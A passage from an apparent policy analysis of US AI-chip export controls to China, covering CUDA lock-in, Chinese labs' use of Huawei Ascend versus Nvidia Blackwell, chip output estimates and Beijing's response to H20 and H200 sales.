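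A higher π makes leaving Nvidia more attractive. Each reversal like the one over the H20 raises π by giving Chinese companies a reason to expect another. Beijing can also raise it without banning anything. CNAS mentions Chinese energy-efficiency rules that discourage the use of certain American chips, and public warnings about their security. If Washington threatens a cut-off to get something from a Chinese laboratory, it also gives that laboratory's engineers more reason to learn to do without Nvidia.

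An example with invented numbers shows how much size matters. Suppose a unit of work costs $15,000 on American chips and $18,000 on domestic ones, and a cut-off would cost an unprepared company $20,000 for each unit it had planned.

| | Start-up | Mid-sized laboratory | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned work (Q) | 2,000 units | 20,000 units | 100,000 units |
| Extra cost of domestic chips | $6 million | $60 million | $300 million |
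| Loss from a cut-off (L) | $40 million | $400 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of porting (S) | $30 million | $80 million | $160 million |
| Porting cost per unit of work | $15,000 | $4,000 | $1,600 |
| Chance of a cut-off above which switching pays | 90% | 35% | 23% |

If all three put the chance of a cut-off at 30 percent, only the large laboratory would switch to domestic chips. The start-up would switch only if it were almost certain of a cut-off. If domestic chips became as cheap as American ones, the mid-sized laboratory's threshold would fall from 35 percent to 20 percent, and it would switch as well.

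The mid-sized laboratory would do better to spend $80 million on porting and keep buying Nvidia chips until somebody stops it than to stay as it is or leave. If the cut-off comes, it moves to domestic chips, pays $60 million more for them and avoids the $400 million loss. A 30 percent chance of being $340 million better off is worth $102 million, which is more than the porting costs. As long as domestic chips cost more, any company does better to port and keep buying Nvidia than to port and leave, provided it can get domestic chips on the day it needs them. Huawei's limited output makes that uncertain, and ported software becomes outdated if nobody uses it, so a careful company will keep some real work on domestic chips.

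Such a company has very little lock-in left, but Nvidia's sales figures would not show this because the company's orders look the same as those of a company with no alternative.

### Computers, cars and phones

Huang argues that CUDA will keep its position because of how communities of developers behave. He told Patel that several hundred million Nvidia chips are in use and that every cloud provider offers them, so anyone who writes software for CUDA can expect it to run almost anywhere. That attracts more developers, who write more software, and he wants the Chinese half of the world's AI developers to keep writing for CUDA.

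Huang is right that computing platforms can last a long time. The x86 processor family has dominated personal computers since the 1980s, and ARM processors run nearly all phones. One reason x86 lasted is that thousands of separate companies sold finished programs for it, and users couldn't adapt those programs to another chip. Apple, which controlled its own operating system, moved its Mac computers from x86 to ARM-based chips in about three years, starting in 2020, and provided software that translated older programs. A big AI laboratory is in a similar position because it owns its source code and runs a few programs on an enormous scale. Huang's description better fits a university group or a small start-up, which downloads other people's code and needs it to work.

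Huang was right to dismiss the comparison with Tesla, since drivers have no code to rewrite when they switch cars. Patel's other example, the iPhone, is closer, because phone owners collect apps. But in China the most used apps, such as WeChat, run on both iPhones and Android phones, so switching is easy. PyTorch has begun to let AI models run on different companies' chips in the same way, though not nearly as well.

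Huawei's phones are a better comparison than either. Washington cut the company off from Google's version of Android in 2019. Huawei built its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which at first ran Android apps. In late 2024 it released a version that doesn't, so Chinese developers had to rewrite their apps for it, and many did. The change took five years and required a huge home market and a company with no other option.

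### What the American laboratories prove

Patel pressed Huang hardest on the American laboratories. He cited Anthropic and Google, as CNAS does, and also OpenAI. OpenAI uses Nvidia chips but writes many of its kernels in Triton, a language it developed that can also compile for other chips. Five large cloud companies provide about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and Patel suggested that customers that large can afford to replace CUDA. Huang answered that most of the chips in those clouds serve outside customers, who want the platform everyone else uses, and that Nvidia contributes heavily to Triton.

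He called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". Google and Amazon invested billions in the company early on, when Nvidia wasn't in a position to, and Anthropic used their chips in return.

If Huang's explanation is right, CNAS relies too heavily on Anthropic as evidence that developers can leave Nvidia without much difficulty, since rich partners gave Anthropic both a reason to move and the means. Google's own move took most of a decade, and it had to design the chips as well as port the software. But Huang's explanation also describes how a Chinese laboratory might leave Nvidia, if a backer with its own chips and a great deal of money decides that it should. Huawei, the large Chinese cloud companies and the Chinese state could all be that backer, but they can't yet offer a chip as good as Google's.

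AI may also make porting easier for everyone. Patel pointed out that a computer can easily check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs, which makes kernel writing a task that AI models learn well. Huang said that Nvidia already uses "a ton of AI" to write its kernels. Chinese laboratories can do the same for Ascend, and their own models are good at coding.

Huang fears that Chinese models will one day run best on Huawei's chips and lead the rest of the world to use those chips too. This, too, could happen only if porting models between chips stayed difficult. If Zhipu can run GLM-5 on chips from seven Chinese companies, Nvidia's engineers can make it run on Nvidia's.

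*Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, a Culpium opinion piece by a Taipei technology columnist who opposes the sales, makes the strongest case he can for the software argument. The argument is that if Chinese AI companies built everything on CUDA, Washington could threaten to cut off their access to it. But CUDA, like the generator in the CNAS comparison, keeps working for customers who already have it, so Washington could stop only new chips, and perhaps updates and technical help. The columnist himself objects that in 25 years of covering Asian technology he has never seen a foreign company build an unassailable position in China.

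### What Chinese laboratories have managed

DeepSeek's attempt to switch from Nvidia chips is the clearest failure. In August 2025 the Financial Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that officials had encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model that January. The training ran into persistent technical problems, and DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful run even after Huawei sent engineers to its offices. It went back to Nvidia for training while it worked on using Ascend for inference. If the report is accurate, even a very strong team with the manufacturer's help could not move its training off Nvidia that year with the time and effort it was willing to spend.

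The same month, Huawei announced that it would open the source code of CANN. In September it said it would do so by the end of 2025, publishing most of the software in full but opening only the compiler's interfaces. With the source code, outside engineers can find out why a kernel is slow and fix it themselves, which Nvidia's largely closed libraries don't allow. Each published fix leaves less work for other companies, so S falls for everyone. But companies still need engineers to do this work, and far more engineers know CUDA than CANN.

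The first notable success with training was Zhipu's GLM-Image, an image generator released in early 2026 that the company says it trained entirely on domestic chips. Wu and colleagues estimate that the model, at 16 billion parameters, is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than Zhipu's largest. GLM-Image therefore shows that the whole chain of software can work on Chinese hardware at a scale where many of the communication problems hardly arise.

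DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said its new Ascend 950 systems would support V4, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training, but none of these statements specified which stage. According to a transcript leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training. He finds no evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

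The strongest evidence that Chinese companies can pre-train a very large model without Nvidia comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Meituan hasn't named the maker, but it said the chips had less memory than an H800. Cunningham infers from this that they were probably an older Ascend model, the 910B, or something similar.

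Meituan's technical account shows what porting involves at this scale. The engineers split the training work across the chips in six ways and invented a seventh for one unusually large part of the model. They designed the model to calculate less and rely more on stored patterns. They also built systems to catch random memory errors and make repeated calculations give identical results. The company says the run finished without going back to an earlier saved version, but nobody outside can verify this. Cunningham finds the account technically consistent, but Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or how much of the chips' capacity it used. The model scores well below the best ones in outside tests.

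Huawei's researchers reported that a tuned run of the company's Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips used about 30 percent of the chips' theoretical computing power for useful calculation. Outside laboratories know the chip less well, so they would probably get a lower percentage on their first attempt.

Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) reports a search of the documentation for the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The search took place in early May 2026, the month before Meituan's disclosure, and Zhipu was the only notable laboratory it could find that reported training on Ascend. Disclosure is patchy, but Chinese companies have every reason to advertise a success on domestic chips, so their silence is fairly good evidence that there were few. Wu and colleagues reach a similar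 view from the job postings. Their best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely use them to pre-train large models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* overstates the case when it describes domestic chips as "increasingly powering both training and inference" of China's best open models, because the evidence is much better for inference than for training.

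### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

In November 2026 outside researchers found a way to check some of this without relying on company disclosures. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presents former OpenAI researcher Will DePue's analysis of models that anyone can download.

The method depends on how PyTorch sets up a new model. PyTorch fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a single starting number, called a seed, and splits the work among parallel threads. Where each number lands depends on how many processing units the chip has. In DePue's simplified example, reported in Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81. Training changes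 most of the numbers, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched for the seed and chip layout that would reproduce the surviving numbers.

He then ran the same software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 surviving rows of numbers from DeepSeek's V4-Flash exactly. An H100, from the older Hopper generation, reproduced the rows from V3, and neither chip could reproduce the other model's. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Six models from four Chinese companies match Blackwell:

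| Company | Last main model that matches Hopper | First models that match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The sixth is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro, which may be a further-trained version of K3.

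The match identifies the chip that created the starting values, and a company could in principle have trained the model on a different chip. That seems unlikely for a run on thousands of chips, because engineers would normally set up a model on the cluster that will train it. A specially configured AMD chip can also produce the Blackwell pattern, though DePue has ruled this out for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five. The traces also do not show where the chips were. Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that they could have been in a data centre outside China, in which case the companies may have broken no export law.

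DePue's findings fit what DeepSeek and Huawei announced about V4. DeepSeek could have pre-trained the model on Blackwell, done some post-training on Ascend and then served it on both. The findings limit the claim that Zhipu is independent, because the newest GLM model DePue could read matches Hopper. He found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's LongCat, which is consistent with the company's account, though the absence of a pattern is weaker evidence than a match.

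The four companies clearly still preferred American chips for their most demanding work in 2026, but it is much less clear that CUDA was the reason. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's lead over Ascend is two to three times as large in training as in inference, so even a laboratory with no existing code would have trained on Blackwell and considered Ascend for inference. Most of the dependence therefore comes from better chips rather than software lock-in.

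The companies also moved from Hopper to Blackwell although Washington had never licensed Blackwell for China, so they stayed on American technology without needing legal chip sales. Huang's warning that a ban drives Chinese developers away from CUDA may apply to Meituan, which had the money for 50,000 chips and used domestic ones, but not to these four companies. If BIS's rule on remote access closes the route through foreign data centres, more Chinese companies will have to use domestic chips, as Meituan did.

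## Whether US sales hold back Chinese chip makers

Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips, which gave a Chinese supplier an order that Nvidia might have won. Supporters of selling advanced US chips to China want Chinese chip makers to get fewer such orders. As Culpium presents their argument, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy from Huawei, Cambricon and other local firms when Nvidia is absent because they can get nothing better. The local firms spend the income on research and factories, and their chips slowly catch up. If Nvidia is allowed to sell in China, the big buyers return to it and its Chinese rivals lose that income.

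Fewer orders would also slow learning. Engineers trace the defects in each batch of chips and adjust the process, so a factory gets better at making a chip by making a lot of them. Designers also learn from their customers. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to leading AI companies that push its chips to their limits and expose weak points, which Nvidia then fixes. Huawei, or a smaller designer such as Moore Threads, could gain in the same way from Chinese laboratories that have to use its chips.

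### When an American chip replaces a Chinese one

Nvidia's sales hold back Chinese chip makers only if those companies lose orders as a result. As long as Chinese makers can sell every chip they produce, Nvidia's sales displace none of theirs.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Chinese buyers want 2.0 million AI chips a year and Chinese companies can make 0.8 million. American companies can then sell up to 1.2 million chips without displacing any Chinese ones. If they sell 1.5 million, buyers need only 0.5 million Chinese chips, and 0.3 million go unsold. On average, each American chip then displaces 0.2 Chinese chips, but each one after the first 1.2 million displaces a whole Chinese chip.

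| US chips sold (millions) | Chinese chips sold | Chinese chips unsold | Average displacement | China's added compute, in US-chip units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | n/a | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.68 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.80 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.00 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a Chinese chip does 60 percent of the work of an American one. China's compute keeps growing even after American chips start to displace Chinese ones, because each American chip is more powerful than the Chinese chip it replaces.

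The example leaves out prices. In a shortage, a chip maker can charge more than it otherwise could, so American sales could reduce Huawei's income even if Huawei still sold every Ascend it made. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, one of Huawei's newest chips, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, though about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei would struggle to keep charging $20,000 if better chips arrived in large numbers.

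### How many chips China can make

SMIC, the chip maker Huawei relies on, has the capacity to make far more Ascend processors than Huawei ships. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into dies) a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis' baseline forecast for Ascend requires at most 20,000 wafers a month. Phone processors and Huawei's domestic rivals compete for the rest. Cambricon wants to make half a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, and SMIC would have to take capacity from other important customers to supply it.

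Many of the dies on each wafer don't work. Export controls keep SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns in a single pass. SMIC uses older machines that need several passes, which probably lowers the yield (the share of dies that work), according to a Taiwanese newspaper report relayed by TrendForce (2025). The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield was close to 40 percent, twice what it had been a year earlier. Huawei has since made its dies smaller, which reduces the chance that each one has a defect. The Ascend 950 combines two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the older 910C used two of about 665.

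SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei therefore has to commit to production long before it knows what Washington and Beijing will allow Nvidia to sell. A sudden influx of American chips could leave it with unsold stock for a while, even if the market is short of chips over the year as a whole.

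Memory is the tightest limit on Chinese chip makers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US ban of December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascends, and expects them to use up the stock in 2026. Its median estimate for that year is 1.5 million Ascends. Half of them are the 950PR model, which uses no HBM and has a cheaper memory with half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM from Chinese factories.

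Even that last figure may be too high. No Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, a survey from November. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is reportedly still in early production runs of HBM3E, and Huawei doesn't disclose who makes the HBM it designs.

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. People familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg that it would make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

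| Year | Ascend chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder |
| 2025 | 200,000 at most | Kessler |
| 2025 | about 300,000 (910C only) | Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 805,000 | SemiAnalysis, in The Decoder |
| 2026 | 600,000 (910C only) | Bloomberg, in IEEE ComSoc |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |

The estimates differ partly because some cover one chip model and others the whole range. Much of the remaining difference probably depends on how many foreign dies and memory stacks each estimator thinks Huawei had stockpiled. Kessler also had a reason to give a low number, because he was defending the controls.

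None of these estimates comes close to what Chinese buyers want. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet even Chinese demand and so was limiting sales abroad, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. His statement is more credible because it disappoints foreign customers Huawei has been courting, though an executive might still exaggerate demand for his products. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, also thinks Chinese demand exceeds supply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). As long as that is true, Huawei can sell every Ascend chip it finishes, and US sales displace almost none of them.

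### Market shares and the 2026 numbers

The most detailed recent count comes from the research firm IDC, reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Chinese customers received 2.008 million AI chips in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's supply rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. IDC's growth rates imply that Chinese customers received about 1.9 million chips in the first half of 2025, and that Nvidia supplied a little under two thirds of them.

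| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | about 95% | not given | Huang |
| First half of 2025 | about 63% | about 16% | Calculated from IDC's growth rates |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | Bernstein, a brokerage |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | IDC |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 8% | about 50% | Bernstein |

IDC's and Bernstein's figures are hard to reconcile. Nvidia's H20 sales collapsed during 2025, which may explain part of the difference for that year, but Bernstein's 8 percent for 2026 is far below what IDC counted. Bernstein may be measuring revenue or computing power instead of units. Huang has also said that Nvidia's share "dropped to zero", and he told shareholders in mid-2026 that the company had yet to earn anything from H200s in China. The 678,000 chips must therefore be other products, which IDC didn't specify and which could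 include smuggled chips.

The IDC figures also make it easy to overestimate displacement. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 in a year while shipments of chips other than GPUs, nearly all of them Chinese, rose by about 450,000, but the fall may not have caused the rise. Huawei was already selling all it could make, and it sold more in 2026 because it made more. Chinese buyers would probably have bought those extra chips even if Nvidia had supplied its usual number.

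If the second half of 2026 matches the first, Nvidia will ship about 1.4 million chips in China over the year and everyone else will ship about 2.7 million. Even if all 2.7 million are Chinese, American companies can sell at least 1.4 million without displacing any of them, plus enough to fill any shortage. Nobody has a good estimate of that shortage. If demand grew by 40 percent in the year to mid-2026, which is modest next to the growth in Nvidia's sales elsewhere, the shortage would be around 1.3 million chips a year. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported waiting in Hong Kong do the work of about a million Ascends, which is less than that shortage.

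In McGuire's scenario of three million H200s, however, those chips and Nvidia's other sales would probably exceed the shortage, leaving some Chinese chips unsold. The H200s would also add more than three times as much compute as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output, which it estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's sales could displace more Chinese chips towards the end of the decade, when China may be making many more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM, hardly more than it makes in 2026 with its stockpile of foreign HBM. But an optimistic calculation for 2030 gives 12 to 18 million.

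Until then, US sales could still hurt Huawei by taking its most useful customers. Xu expects many Chinese developers to begin training models on the 950DT in 2027. If they could buy H200s, they might stay with Nvidia. Huawei would still sell all its Ascend chips, but more would go to telecoms companies and government offices, which run finished models and find fewer faults, so CANN would improve more slowly. This is the best remaining argument for holding Huawei back through sales, but the effect is very hard to measure.

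### What Chinese chip makers live on

Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026. Its total revenue is around $126 billion a year, most of it from phones, network equipment and other products. It spent about 180 billion yuan, or $25 billion, on research in 2024. That is about twice its expected AI chip revenue, so Huawei can keep developing the chips through several bad years.

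CXMT depends even less on Ascend orders. It made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly from ordinary computer and phone memory. Its shares began trading in July on the STAR Market, Shanghai's exchange for technology companies. A lack of money would therefore not explain a failure to produce enough HBM for Huawei.

Smaller designers are more exposed because they sell little except AI chips. Cambricon's revenue was about 1.2 billion yuan in 2024, but it took in 2.9 billion in the first half of 2025 as Chinese buyers looked for alternatives to Nvidia. IDC counted around 100,000 Cambricon chips in the first half of 2026, so the company's target of 500,000 for the year looks very ambitious.

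Three Chinese chip designers had no trouble raising money in December 2025 and January 2026, just when American competition seemed about to return. Moore Threads listed in Shanghai on 5 December, three days before Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, and its shares rose more than fivefold on the first day. MetaX listed there nine days after the announcement, and its shares rose even more on their debut. Biren raised about $700 million in Hong Kong in early January. First-day prices in Shanghai often swing widely, though, and buyers may have guessed that Beijing would keep the H200 out.

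### What Beijing was doing before 2022

China has tried to build its own chip industry for decades, and its policy of replacing foreign technology with Chinese products, called domestic substitution, is much older than the AI chip controls. In the 1990s, Project 909 created the chip maker Huahong with help from the Japanese company NEC. In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan from the Finance Ministry, the China Development Bank, the state tobacco company and others. The 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

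A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, after Washington had acted against ZTE and Huawei. Beijing added a third in 2024, with 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined. Part of that increase is probably a response to the controls. But the first fund and the 70 percent target can't have been a response to them, because American companies were selling China almost any commercial chip it wanted at the time.

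The early money achieved little. In 2020 imports still made up more than four fifths of the chips sold in China, and in 2022 investigators detained several of the Big Fund's managers on suspicion of corruption. Chinese AI companies kept buying Nvidia chips even after Huawei launched its first Ascend for training in 2019, which supports Huang's view that the controls gave Huawei its customers. But a shortage of Ascends may also explain this, because Huawei could no longer have its chips made at TSMC from September 2020 and had few to sell.

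### Supercomputers and phones

Supercomputers provided an early test of what happens when the US refuses to sell chips to China. China's National University of Defense Technology built Tianhe-2 with Intel processors, and it became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013. In 2015 the US Commerce Department refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade, because it suspected that the university's machines contributed to nuclear weapons work. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new Chinese machine that used only Chinese processors, took first place with nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed.

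The dates don't support the common account that the ban backfired. An earlier version of Sunway's processor was running in a supercomputer by 2011, and nobody designs, manufactures and installs a new processor on that scale in little over a year. The refusal did directly affect Tianhe-2. The university developed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace Intel's, and the upgraded machine appeared in the 2018 rankings, about three years later than planned. Its theoretical peak speed was about 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second), as planned, though it still contained Intel processors.

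Huawei's case involved far more money. The US government restricted Huawei's purchases in May 2019, and in 2020 it extended the rules to foreign factories that use American tools, so TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand, and its total revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC made at 7 nanometres. TSMC had been making Huawei's phone processors at 5 nanometres in 2020, so after three years and a great deal of spending, Huawei was still a generation behind.

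The restrictions changed Huawei's behaviour. Xu told customers that the restrictions forced the company to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. In September 2026 he said that Huawei would not accept a future in which others decide whether to sell chips to China. He has an interest in saying this, but Huawei bought its chips from TSMC while it could, and what it has done since fits his account.

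Huawei therefore has the same reason to build its own chips whether or not Nvidia sells the H200, because licences for Alibaba or Tencent don't reopen TSMC to Huawei or let it buy high-bandwidth memory. The same restrictions also keep its output down. Huawei acknowledged in 2025 that mainland China would lag in manufacturing "for a relatively long time". In a market this short of chips, the bans on chipmaking machines and memory limit the number of Ascend chips much more than competition from Nvidia could.

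### Studies of Chinese innovation under controls

In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola, Mattoo and Timmis (2024) found that US restrictions reduced both the number and the quality of Chinese firms' patents. They linked the decline to less collaboration with American inventors.

In *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei used US and Chinese patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had diverged in each field. Chinese firms produced more patents in fields with greater divergence, but they were less productive and worth less to investors. These correlations don't establish that divergence caused either result, but they suggest that patent counts are a poor way to judge whether US sales hold back Chinese chip makers. A firm can obtain many patents while reinventing something it used to buy.

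The best evidence that a cut-off can encourage innovation comes from 2010, when China tightened its limits on rare earth exports. Alfaro, Fadinger, Schymik and Virananda found that industries elsewhere that relied on rare earths then innovated more and increased their exports. Those industries could learn to use less of a mineral while still buying the best machines and components from anywhere, whereas Chinese chip makers have to replace the machines as well. None of these studies isolates AI chips after 2022, so they provide little evidence about how fast Huawei would have improved if Nvidia had stayed.

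### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Kumar (2025), an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that US export controls made chips a matter of national pride and set off a wave of investment in Chinese suppliers, while the United States lost one of its largest potential markets. Huang and Sacks share much of this view. It explains well why companies such as Meituan, which might have bought from Nvidia, now train on domestic chips. But selling again wouldn't necessarily undo the change. Kumar doubts that American companies will regain their share even if Washington drops the controls, because the investment has already happened.

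Culpium and CNAS think China would have replaced foreign chips anyway. Culpium's columnist accepts that losing Nvidia "may raise the temperature a little" but thinks Beijing had decided to replace them long before. Brady Wang of the research firm Counterpoint, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, also expects China to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not Nvidia can sell there. The columnist adds that Nvidia promotes its chips for use in chip manufacturing. Its cuLitho library speeds up the calculations behind the patterns that factories print on silicon. Sales could help the Chinese chip maker SMIC, though it's unclear how much, since a factory needs far fewer AI chips for this than a laboratory needs to train a model.

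US export controls didn't start China's chip effort, since Beijing's money and targets came first. But they did send Chinese chip makers customers who had preferred Nvidia, and those customers probably improved Huawei's Ascend chips sooner than state funding alone would have. Selling Nvidia's H200s to China in 2026 would win back some of those customers without leaving Huawei's factories idle. US sales could starve Huawei of revenue only if Huawei had more chips than it could sell, which probably won't happen until near the end of the decade, and if Beijing kept admitting American chips while Chinese ones piled up. Beijing's record with foreign suppliers makes it unlikely to do so.

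## How China responded when the H20 and H200 were offered

The US government allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20 in 2025 and the much stronger H200 in 2026, and both times Beijing kept most of the chips out. These two offers are the most direct test so far of the argument for selling, because the US allowed the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips. Beijing published few of its instructions, so outsiders know about them mainly from unnamed officials and company employees who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg and the Financial Times.

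### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia expected to sell many H20s when Washington lifted its ban on the chip in July 2025. It had sold about a million in 2024 and still had more than half a million in stock. Reuters reported at the end of July that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC.

That same week the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden feature that would let somebody track the chip or shut it down remotely. The worry had some basis, since the regulator cited a proposal by American lawmakers, then before Congress, to require exported AI chips to report their location. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and nobody has published evidence of one in the H20.

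In August, Chinese officials asked Tencent, ByteDance and other firms why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported that officials discouraged the H20 most strongly for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior officials and helped prompt the guidance. If so, his televised argument for selling the chips made Chinese firms less likely to buy them, though Beijing may have used the insult to justify guidance it already intended to give.

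Late that month Nvidia told investors that its latest quarterly revenue included no H20 sales to China. It said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if the "geopolitical" issues went away, Fortune (2025) reported. It sold about $50 million worth that quarter, or some 4,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each. Kress said large orders never arrived because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China, according to TrendForce.

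In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to stay under the US limits. Some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The order went further than the H20 guidance, which had discouraged purchases but not forbidden them.

By October, Washington had licensed some H20 sales, but the Chinese government was discouraging customers from buying. Huang told a conference that month that Nvidia was "100% out of China" and blamed American policy, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. American policy did keep Blackwell out.

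### The H200 in 2026

Trump opened H200 sales in December 2025, and BIS set the terms in January. The terms capped sales to China at half of US sales and protected American supply. Buyers also had to follow export-compliance procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Financial Express. Testing there meant that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, would enter the United States, where Washington could collect its 25 percent tariff.

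Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s, far more than Nvidia had available, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some of those orders may have been inflated, because customers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order tend to order more. Nvidia reportedly wanted full payment in advance, which would protect it if Beijing blocked the purchases. By March, Nvidia had orders and had restarted production, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

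Chinese customs officers told shipping agents in January that the H200 could not enter the country. About two weeks later, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 of the chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) reported on 28 January. Officials had not yet settled the conditions, and one person told Reuters that the terms were too restrictive for customers to turn the approvals into orders. Beijing later told technology companies to pause their H200 orders while the State Council, China's cabinet, pushed a security review of supply chains.

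The US Commerce Department had cleared about ten buyers by mid-May, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and distributors such as Lenovo, but none had received a chip. Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that month, hoping to get deliveries started.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a critic of Nvidia, released official figures showing that companies had asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approvals, made from December 2025 to May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). Alibaba had sought about 950,000, while the other three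 got everything they asked for (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*).

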